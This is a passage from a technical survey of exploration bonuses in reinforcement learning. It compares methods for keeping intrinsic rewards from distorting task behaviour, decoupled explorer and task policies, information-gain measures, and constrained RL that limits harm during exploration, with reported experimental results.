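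V_task is the task return that the current policy expects from the state, and Q_task the return from taking action a first. The second makes the same comparison for the bonus:

A_bonus = λb + γV_bonus(s′) − V_bonus(s)

If A_task is negative but the sum of the two is not, the bonus makes a bad action look good, so ADOPS lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero. If A_task is zero or positive but the sum is negative, the bonus makes a good action look bad, so ADOPS raises the bonus until the sum is zero. Otherwise, ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

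In the screen example with λ at 0.1, an agent that always does the task would lose 0.035 in task return by looking at the screen once, and would earn a bonus of 0.1. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.035, so looking no longer increases the agent's total return. At λ = 0.03 the bonus is already too small to make looking worthwhile, and ADOPS changes nothing. ADOPS deducts nothing at the end of an episode and doesn't require episodes to end. It also doesn't need the future-agnostic assumption, so in principle it can handle any form of empowerment.

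The method's weak point is its value estimates. Ideally, it would compare actions using the returns of the best possible policy, but these are unknown during training. The practical version uses the current policy instead. The proof that this version preserves the best policies assumes that the current policy's values are exact and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would reliably improve. If the values are learned, the guarantee also depends on the estimates converging.

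Estimates of task return are poor early in training, and they may contain nothing useful before the agent has found any task reward. If every estimate is zero, A_task is zero for every action, so ADOPS never lowers a bonus and the agent still receives the full bonus for watching the screen. This is another form of the empty-constraint problem from the previous section.

Because the early estimates are poor, Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that starts with the ordinary bonus and phases in the correction during training. PIES also starts with the ordinary bonus, but lowers it to zero on a schedule instead of correcting it.

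### The test on Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, using RND as the bonus and PPO as the learning algorithm. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Runs | Final task return compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | Never scored |
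| GRM, one-step delay, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, one-step delay, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, though not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average, but not significantly |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher on average, but not significantly |

PBIM failed because its deductions were so large, as the arithmetic suggests. Forbes and colleagues found deductions of around 10¹⁹ in the training data, and the agents almost immediately chose to stand still with near certainty. One run of each version would normally be weak evidence, but the cause is clear enough that more runs would probably have ended the same way. GRM did better with shorter delays, which fits the same explanation. The researchers tried a range of delays and chose one step for the full comparison.

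PIES did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus weight approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. The agents apparently still needed the bonus at that point. PIES may have started well because its weight was falling from RND's usual value of 1, which may be too high for this game. ADOPES with half the bonus also learned faster than the other versions, which supports this explanation.

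The evidence that ADOPES outperforms plain RND is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers tested three versions of their method and the usual correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. The evidence that all three versions beat PIES, GRM and PBIM is much stronger. The comparison did not include EIPO, which adjusts the weight on the bonus instead of the bonus itself. The experiment also did not test the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Testing it would require agents that come close to the best possible policy, and the comparison measured only how much task reward the agents had learned to collect.

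### Potentials over what the agent knows

PBIM cancels the whole bonus by the end of each episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object in *BAMDP Shaping* that this is wrong for a bonus that reflects information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They make the potential a function of the agent's knowledge instead.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) treats learning as a decision problem of its own. Its state combines the agent's physical situation with its history h, everything the agent has observed since training began. A potential φ(h) can measure how much the agent has found out, for example by counting the different states it has visited. At each step, the agent receives a bonus of γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). If nothing resets the potential between episodes, these bonuses cancel over the agent's lifetime, as they do in the 1999 proof.

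Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about such potentials. One concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. In this setting, a shaping reward preserves the best learning algorithm in every problem if and only if it comes from a potential over histories. In a small test, each algorithm had ten pulls to divide between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first helped the outer process find good algorithms sooner. Using the same number directly as a bonus produced algorithms that stuck with that machine even when it was the worse one.

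The other result applies to ordinary training, where the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return in each episode. Here the shaped return still includes the potential at the end of the episode, so a policy that discovers more can earn a higher shaped return than one that is better at the task. Lidayan and colleagues require the potential to be bounded and never to fall, so it can rise by any given amount only a limited number of times. After some point in training, no policy can raise it by more than a tiny amount, and the best policy for the shaped reward is then almost as good at the task as the best policy for the task alone.

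In one example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. Its bonus is based on a potential equal to the number of different levers it has tried, which can rise at most 100 times. Over 32 runs, the agent tried more levers on average than an agent without a bonus, and it still settled on the correct one. With a bonus for varied behaviour over the last ten pulls, which never runs out, the agent kept leaving the correct lever to pull others.

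As with information gain, the proof does not establish how long the effect takes to become small. The agent may also gain by finishing sooner if it can end an episode early and the shaping rewards stop when it does. For example, when γ is 0.9, a potential that has settled at 1 adds 0.9ᴺ − 1 to the discounted return of an episode of N steps, which is −0.65 for ten steps and −0.995 for fifty. This incentive suits a task where the agent should reach a goal quickly, but not a game in which death ends the episode. Subtracting a constant from the potential, so that it settles at zero, would remove the incentive.

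### The Mountain Car test

Lidayan and colleagues tested their approach on the usual version of Mountain Car, in which the car receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches a flag on a hill or 200 steps pass. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up, so the car must first build up speed by driving up the opposite slope. Distance from the bottom of the valley, in either direction, is an obvious measure of progress. They used this distance in three ways and ran PPO ten times for each.

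Adding the distance as a plain bonus got the car further up the slopes early in training. But reaching the flag ends the episode, so the agent learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, probably because the car has to roll back down between swings and loses the potential it has just gained.

The version that worked used the greatest distance so far in training, smoothed over time, as the potential. Rolling back brings no extra penalty because a maximum never falls, and the width of the valley limits how large the potential can get. The car explored further sooner and reached the flag reliably after less training than without shaping, and it showed no sign of avoiding the flag. However, the researchers knew what mattered in this task. A designer who could not name a useful measure of progress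 would have to use something more general, such as a count of states.

They also sketch a conversion for prediction-error bonuses. The error goes up and down, so it can't serve directly as the potential, and they split it into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential over states, equal to the error of a fixed model, which draws the agent to unfamiliar places. The second is a potential over knowledge, equal to the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy television can't raise this accuracy indefinitely, and the ordinary potential gives no net reward for staying put. The fixed model and the examples can change between episodes but not during one. Each such conversion takes some thought, whereas PBIM and GRM work with any future-agnostic bonus unchanged.

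### What agents do in practice

Most of these experiments measure reward, which shows only indirectly whether a bonus has changed an agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined behaviour directly on five MiniGrid maps. They compared agents that had no bonus with agents trained with a count bonus, a bonus for random action (entropy) or ICM, each with and without GRM, and ran every combination ten times.

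GRM's effect on learning was mixed. On the larger DoorKey map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in six of ten runs with GRM and four of ten without it. On a map with a red and a blue door, the plain count bonus succeeded in all ten runs, but adding GRM reduced this to seven. On the smaller DoorKey map, GRM delayed learning for all three bonuses. On a map of four connected rooms, every bonus except entropy with GRM did worse than no bonus. The researchers tuned the bonus weight for each method and map. For the count bonus, they chose a much smaller weight with GRM on the four-room and two-door maps, so some of the differences there may come from the weight.

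To measure behaviour, they recorded how often trained agents visited each square and added up the differences from the agents without a bonus. The sum is 0 if the visit patterns are identical and 2 if they have no squares in common. They left out the larger DoorKey map, which most agents had not learned.

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
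| Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the baseline in only five of the twelve comparisons. This does not contradict the theorem, because several routes can be equally good and an agent trained with GRM may choose a different one from an agent trained without a bonus. The baseline was also imperfect, since agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs on each of the small DoorKey and two-door maps. In the empty room, agents trained with the entropy bonus and GRM ended up far from the baseline because they had found a better route. Comparing separate groups of agents without a bonus would have shown how much of the divergence is ordinary variation between runs.

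Training was also short. The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of steps, but its settings of 1,000 rounds of 2,048 steps imply about two million. In the earlier experiments by Forbes and colleagues, some GRM agents on the 8 × 8 DoorKey map needed longer than that to converge. A guarantee about the best policy does not cover an agent that stops training before reaching that policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the choice of bonus should also depend on the task's difficulty and the available computation.

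## Separating exploration from the task and directing it by the task

The methods so far use a single policy both to explore and to do the task, so the designer has to stop the bonus from changing that policy's final behavior. The designer can instead train two policies. The first collects data and may earn the bonus, while the second learns from the same data using only the task reward. The designer then deploys only the second.

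With this separation, the bonus cannot make the deployed policy prefer the random screen to the task, however large its weight. But if the explorer watches the screen in every episode, its data will contain no task rewards, and the deployed policy cannot learn the task from that data no matter how long it trains. The separation also does not limit the damage the explorer can do while it collects data.

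### Learning from another policy's data

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) call this design Decoupled RL, or DeRL, in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. The explorer maximises the usual mix of task reward and exploration bonus, and the task policy trains on the same steps using only the task reward.

The difficulty is that the task policy would have acted differently. Many algorithms assume that the data come from the policy they are improving. One version of DeRL uses such an algorithm, an actor-critic method, and reweights each step as EIPO does, multiplying its influence by the importance weight

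ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the explorer makes the correct move with probability 0.025 and watches the screen with probability 0.925, while the task policy makes the correct move with probability 0.9 and watches with probability 0.025. A correct move then has a weight of 36, and watching the screen has a weight of 0.027. One correct move counts as much as about 1,300 steps of watching, so the updates depend heavily on which of these rare moves happen to be in the batch.

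Another version uses Q-learning, which trains its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The formula assumes the best next action, whatever the explorer actually did, so it needs no correction. But it works only if the explorer has tried the good actions.

Schäfer and colleagues tested DeRL on two small problems. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row of a square grid at each step and chooses left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and a small penalty for each move to the right. Exploring the whole grid leads to the goal, so pursuing the bonus helps with the task. In Hallway, the agent has to walk to a goal in a corridor and stay there to keep receiving reward. The bonus conflicts with this task, particularly when there are unexplored cells beyond the goal.

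In the DeRL experiments, the weight λ on the intrinsic reward ranged from 0.01 to 100. On a 10 × 10 DeepSea, two of the three DeRL versions came close to the best return at almost every weight, while agents with a single policy were more sensitive, especially to large weights. On Hallway, no method learned much when the weight was very large or very small, and DeRL was only slightly more robust. Varying how fast the bonus shrinks gave similar results. In DeRL, the task policy's objective doesn't include λ, but λ still affects the data that policy learns from.

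These are the average returns with a count bonus at λ = 1 on the eight larger tasks. Each average covers evaluations throughout training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the final result. The two Hallway numbers are the distance to the goal and the number of cells beyond it.

| Task | No bonus | Bonus, one policy | DeRL, actor-critic | DeRL, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
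| DeepSea 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 20, 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Hallway 20, 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30, 0 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30, 30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The actor-critic version beat the single policy with a bonus on four tasks and lost on four. Its clearest gains were on the two longest Hallways, where a single policy had done worse with the bonus than without it. On DeepSea, where the bonus does little harm, the separation mostly slowed learning. The Q-learning version did well on DeepSea but failed on every Hallway.

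Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the explorer and the task policy diverge. On the 14 × 14 DeepSea, the importance weights became unstable at about the same times as the task policy's return dropped, and clipping the weights made little difference. Training the explorer on the bonus alone increased the divergence. With this training, the task policy still solved a small DeepSea, even though the explorer never earned high returns there, but it appeared to perform worse on Hallway.

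Their remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence between the explorer and the task policy, which kept the two close and made returns steadier. But the penalty also makes them less separate, because a task policy penalised for departing from the explorer no longer optimises the task reward alone, and the bonus can influence it through the explorer's behaviour. Penalising only the explorer avoids this but restricts exploration. Decoupled-RND, the baseline in the EIPO tests, uses a similar penalty.

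### Letting the task policy help collect the data

Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train the explorer on the bonus alone but let both policies influence each action. Their method, DEEP, chooses actions with probability proportional to

π_task(a | s) × π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the explorer gives watching the screen a probability of 0.9 and taking the next step of the task 0.1. If the task policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the agent watches the screen 69% of the time. Once the task policy gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the agent watches it only 8% of the time. Exploration therefore decreases as the task policy becomes more certain, without a preset schedule.

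DEEP also recalculates the bonus each time it reuses a stored step, which avoids the stale bonuses described in the section on decay. It updates the explorer quickly because an explorer that learns only between episodes tends to go to the most novel state and stay there until the episode ends, by which time the state is no longer novel.

Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with SAC alone and with SAC plus an ordinary bonus on four simulated control tasks, running each method eight times. On the original tasks, which need little exploration, the ordinary bonus seriously hurt performance on two, while DEEP matched or slightly beat SAC on all four. On harder versions with sparse rewards, DEEP learned fastest, while the ordinary bonus helped on two tasks and hurt on two. They also tested a variant that learned separate value estimates for the task and the bonus but trained one policy on their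 sum. This variant never beat the ordinary bonus, so separate estimates do not explain DEEP's advantage.

DEEP is not always faster than SAC. In a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, SAC found the goal sooner by moving randomly than DEEP did by covering the corridor systematically. But when the corridor had a reward of 0.1 near the start and a reward of 1 at the far end, SAC settled on the smaller reward, while DEEP went on to find the larger one.

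In *Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Bagot, Mets and colleagues, 2022), the task policy learns when to explore. It has an extra action that puts an explorer in control for a fixed number of steps. If the explorer watches the screen for five steps, calling it cuts the value of the task to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of what it was, so a policy that already knows the task learns not to call it. On Atari games, the method did about as well as adding a weighted bonus, though it fell short of weighted RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Adding an explorer whose bonus was pure random noise did no visible harm. On Pitfall!, the explorers were drawn to things that lose points. The task policy ignored the explorers and stood still, which avoided losing points but left it with a score of zero and no new discoveries.

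*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* connects the exploration policies to a base policy through their parameters. Several explorers start as copies of the base policy, and each trains for a number of steps on its own bonus. The method then computes how a small change in the base policy would have changed each trained explorer, and uses this to move the base policy in the direction that raises the explorers' task return. This improves the base policy's own task return only indirectly.

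### Training the task policy after exploration

The task policy can be trained after exploration ends. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lets an explorer use its whole budget of interactions, then trains a new policy from scratch on all the recorded data. This final training is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids high value estimates for actions the data barely cover, because the new policy might otherwise choose an action based on an overestimate it can no longer test. The paper argues that DeRL lacks this pessimistic training step and that the separation depends on it. Retraining also lets the designer show the policy rare successes more often without changing how the explorer behaves. Retraining raised average performance by 14% and 26% with two existing algorithms on simulated robot tasks, and by 165% with a third algorithm on two movement tasks with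 sparse rewards.

A policy trained only on recorded data can also end up in states that the data rarely covers, where its predictions are poor and it has no way to correct them. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on 31 tasks and then trained new agents on the first agents' complete records. The new agents usually did worse, even though they had the same data, because small differences in training led them into states that the first agents had rarely visited. In a maze, the typical place on the first agent's final route appeared 650 times in the data, while the typical place on a new agent's route appeared only about 55 times.

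Adding exploration to the recorded data helped because the data then covered more states. But on two hard tasks, data from an explorer that ignored the task gave much worse results than data from an agent pursuing the task. On one of them, mixing the task reward with the bonus worked better than using either alone. Letting the new agent collect about 10% of the data itself was enough to restore performance. It therefore seems better for the task policy to do some of the acting than to learn entirely from the explorer.

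Go-Explore takes the separation furthest, because its main version explores without any learned policy. *Go-Explore* (2019) proposes collecting "stepping stones", returning to promising ones and exploring from there. In the version described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the program groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of the best route found to each cell. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores the simulator to it and takes random actions, adding any new cells it reaches to the archive. Novelty influences which cells the program picks but is never used as a reward.

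This search produces sequences of actions that may fail if anything changes. A second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, therefore trains a policy to match or beat the best sequences in a version of the game with added randomness. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search found routes worth 24,758 points on average, and the trained policies scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules, the trained policies averaged 6,954.

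A simulated robot arm task allowed a direct comparison between Go-Explore and a count bonus. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore found no reward in a billion frames of training, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, although touching it earned a bonus. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and its second phase produced reliable policies in 99% of cases.

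Restoring earlier states is possible in a simulator but rarely outside one. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back to each cell, which averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge when the designers specified which features of the game mattered. The choice of cells also matters because, if each cell is a reduced image of the screen, a display of random pictures could keep adding new cells. The final policy would still pursue only the score, but the search would waste much of its effort.

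### What information is worth to the task

An explorer that knows which discoveries could help with the task can avoid this waste. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the gain in achievable task return:

V_I(s, h) = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here h is everything the agent has observed, h₀ is what it knew at the start, and V* is the expected return of the best possible learner from state s. In the screen example, the best return is 0.349 both before and after the agent watches, if it starts the task from the same place, so the random screen's value of information is zero, however surprising the pictures are.

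Now suppose the task lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. An agent that guesses has an expected return of 0.174. A sign that shows the right door raises this to 0.349, so the information is worth 0.174. If reading the sign takes one step, the agent still gets 0.314, which is much better than guessing.

Information gain does not distinguish between information that helps with the task and information that doesn't. Reading the sign reveals which of two possibilities is true, a gain of log 2, or 0.69. Opening a box that contains one of 32 equally likely pictures gives a gain of log 32, or 3.47, five times as much, although knowing the picture does not help with the task.

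The value of information is hard to use directly as a bonus, because calculating V* means solving the whole learning problem. The value of information also depends on the agent's initial beliefs and how heavily it discounts future rewards. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on an adequate plant, with a 10% chance that a nearby bush is better. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, its best choice is to eat where it is without checking the bush.

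### Learning what is relevant

Agents can learn which information matters if they train on many related problems. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot gets one episode to look around and is rewarded only for its cooking afterwards. Training both stages on the final result is difficult because the robot can't learn to cook until it finds the ingredients, and finding them earns nothing until it can cook.

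Their method, DREAM, breaks this circle by giving each training kitchen a label μ. The task policy receives a summary z of the label, so it can learn to cook before the explorer has learned anything. Training rewards good cooking but charges for every bit of information in z:

task policy: maximise task return − c × I(z ; μ)

explorer: maximise I(τ ; z)

Here I is mutual information, c is the penalty weight, and τ is the record of the exploration episode. Because of the penalty, z tends to retain the location of the ingredients and lose the colour of the walls. The explorer is then rewarded only for observations that reveal what is in z, so it gets no reward for watching a random screen. In a new kitchen, which has no label, the task policy uses the explorer's record instead.

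Liu and colleagues prove that the two objectives together lead to the best exploration and the best task performance, given flexible enough policies and enough training problems. In their experiments, which included a 3D navigation task with sparse rewards, DREAM earned returns 90% higher than earlier methods and adapted to a new problem in two episodes. But it needs a supply of labelled problems similar to the new one, so an agent facing its first kitchen has no basis for deciding what belongs in z.

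Language models can supply some of this background knowledge. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2023) gives a language model a description of the agent's situation and asks it to suggest goals. The agent earns a bonus when a description of what it has just done closely matches a suggestion, but only once per goal in each episode. In the game Crafter and a simulated tidying task, this led agents to try more sensible behaviours, and they usually performed as well or better on later tasks. The suggestions reflect what is generally useful in such situations, and the bonus doesn't depend on whether they help with the particular task.

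### The alarm that most bonuses ignore

A bonus can even fail to make the agent gather information of any kind. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Playing keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

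To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent could use its own record to simulate what another policy would have observed. An agent that inspects can do this for every policy, because it knows the display's rule and hears the same alarm. An agent that plays cannot simulate the inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, the agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. If a policy inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in simulating the inspection is (1 − s)/2, even after unlimited listening.

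The best policies for each reward are as follows:

| Reward | Best policies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Never inspect | Any finite horizon of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Never inspect | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | Never inspect | Any discount factor below 1, or the long-run average |
| Information gain or Brier gain | Always inspect | Any finite horizon, or any discount factor below 1 |
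| Information gain or Brier gain | Every policy ties | Infinite total without discounting |

The count bonus favours playing because a live display produces a wider range of observations. Surprise also favours playing because, although the first observation is equally unpredictable either way, the display's random colours add one bit of surprise each time it changes. Empowerment favours playing because the buttons control the digits. None of these rewards measures whether the agent has learned anything about the alarm.

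Brier gain is the squared size of the change in the agent's beliefs. Like information gain, it favours inspection because inspecting answers part of the question immediately. Without discounting, early answers lose their advantage. Under the prior in the example, ten silent checks leave only about a one in a thousand chance that the alarm will ever ring. An agent that only listens therefore becomes almost certain on average, and every policy ends with the same total of two bits. However long the agent listens, the alarm could still ring later, but the average gives those cases almost no weight.

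Other measures of changing beliefs can fail even with few possible worlds. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. If its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in its beliefs, it gets 1.875 for learning all four and 3 for learning three. The slower, less informative choice gets a higher reward because the agent's beliefs change three times instead of once. Information gain correctly gives four bits for the first choice and three for the second.

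Viteri and colleagues prove general conditions under which information gain and Brier gain have this advantage. If there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world a nonzero probability, then any strict improvement in exploration raises the undiscounted total of either reward. If some policy can learn everything that any other policy could, the best policies for these rewards are exactly those that learn all of it. With infinitely many possible worlds, the guarantee needs further conditions, which the alarm violates.

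They also construct a score, based directly on the simulation errors, that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. A small study compared policies that minimised the average simulation error over three steps with policies that maximised Brier gain. When tested on the hardest four-step case, the error-minimising policies did better in 18 of 22 sets of worlds. All these results concern the best policies for each reward, which a learning algorithm may not find.

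The failures on the alarm do not depend on the size of the bonus. Multiplying a reward by λ multiplies every policy's total by λ, so an empowerment bonus ranks playing above inspecting at a weight of 0.001 just as it does at 1. If the task depends on knowing about the alarm, the best policy inspects when the weight is small enough for the task reward to outweigh the bonus. But an agent that has not yet earned any task reward has only the bonus to learn from, and at any positive weight this bonus leads it away from inspecting.

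## Limits on cost and harm while the agent explores

Separating the explorer from the task policy does not limit the harm the explorer does while it collects data. The designer can measure that harm separately and set a limit on it.

### Costs as constraints

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the usual rewards. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a policy is

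J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and the designer sets a limit d. The agent's problem is then to

maximise J_mix(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This constraint applies to harm, whereas Uchibe and Doya's applies to the task reward. It also differs from a fixed penalty, which a large enough bonus can outweigh.

If the world is small and the agent knows how it works, finding a policy within the limit is easy, because linear programming gives the exact answer. But an exploring agent has to estimate the costs. After it has tried an action N times, its estimate of the average cost is typically wrong by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the costs. A count-based novelty bonus of 1/√N therefore draws the agent towards the states where its cost estimates are least reliable. The estimates are even less reliable when harms are rare. Suppose that each step of watching the screen has a 2% chance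 of breaking some equipment. An agent that watches for 30 steps has a 55% chance of seeing no breakage, and it would then estimate the cost as zero.

### Raising the price of harm

The most common way to enforce the limit is a multiplier μ that acts as a price on cost. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve

min over μ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J(π) − μ( J_C(π) − d ) ]

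where J is the expected return. Their algorithm, RCPO, runs three updates at different speeds. The fastest trains a value function on the penalised reward r − μc. A slower update moves the policy towards actions with a higher penalised value. The slowest changes the multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + η( J_C(π) − d ))

The step size η is small so that the policy has time to adapt to each price before the price changes again.

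With an exploration bonus, the penalised reward becomes r + λb − μc. In the screen example with λ at 0.1, watching for ever is worth 1 and doing the task is worth 0.349. If watching carries a 2% risk of a breakage at each step, and each breakage has a cost of 1, its expected cost is 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The task has no cost, and an agent without a bonus would have no reason to watch. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and η is 0.1. The bonus makes the agent watch, so the cost is 0.15 over the limit and μ rises by 0.015 per round of training. The agent prefers the task once 1 − 0.2μ is below 0.349, which requires μ to exceed 3.257 and takes 218 rounds. If each round contains 100 steps, the agent breaks the equipment about 436 times before it first switches to the task.

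The multiplier then starts to fall, because the task's cost of zero is 0.05 under the limit. After three rounds of the task, μ is below 3.257 again and the agent returns to the screen for one round. This cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost is 0.2/4 = 0.05, exactly the limit, but the cost in every fourth round is 0.2, four times the limit. A neural network policy would change more gradually, but multiplier methods tend to oscillate around the limit.

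Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit. The proof assumes, among other things, that whenever a policy exceeds the limit, some small change to it would lower its cost. The guarantee does not cover what the agent does before convergence.

They tested RCPO on six simulated robots, without an exploration bonus, and required each robot to keep its average motor torque below 25% to prolong the life of its motors. The table gives the final torque and reward:

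| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

RCPO ended below the limit or close to it on every robot, and slightly exceeded it on three. The same fixed penalty was too weak for the swimmer and so strong for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. RCPO clearly failed on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward that way as it did with RCPO.

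### Checking the limit at every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep every policy within the limit during training. Their method, CPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost, and how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
2. Among policies close to the current one, find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. "Close" means that the average KL divergence between the two is at most δ.
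3. If no nearby policy is within the limit, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as fast as possible.
4. Shorten the step until the estimates confirm that it meets both conditions.

CPO also uses a multiplier, but computes it from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous value. In the screen example, if CPO started from the task policy and estimated the risk accurately, it would let the agent choose the screen in at most a quarter of its episodes, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

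The predictions in the second step are approximate, so the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the bound guarantees nothing here. CPO's good behaviour in practice therefore has to come from its estimates being better than the worst case.

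"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, CPO, on simulated robots rewarded either for running in a circle wider than the safe area or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. The ordinary multiplier method usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it earlier in training. With a four-legged robot, it kept the cost roughly within the limit until around the 350th update. The robot then learned to run, and the cost jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough to offset the new source of reward. An exploration bonus is meant to produce discoveries of this kind. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent within the limit but greatly reduced its reward.

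A barrier raises the price before the agent reaches the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract a logarithmic term from the objective, which acts like a multiplier of

1 / ( τ( d − J_C ) )

until this reaches τ, a constant that the designer chooses. In the screen example with τ at 10, the price is 2 when the cost is zero and rises to 10 when the cost is within 0.01 of the limit. It equals 3.257, the price at which the agent is indifferent between the screen and the task, at a cost of about 0.019. An agent that could adjust how often it watches would settle there, well under the limit of 0.05. Yang and colleagues also add an intrinsic reward of their own, which switches on only near the limit and only for changes that reduce cost.

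### When cost estimates are too low

All these methods depend on the estimated cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that this estimate tends to be too low. When an agent exceeds its limit, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost, which include actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.05, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. At least one estimate is too low three times in four, so the lower estimate averages 0.04.

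Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from CPO and a multiplier method with the true costs, which they measured by running each policy for 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost. Dangerous states therefore looked safe, and any reward there attracted the agent. A novelty bonus would add to this attraction.

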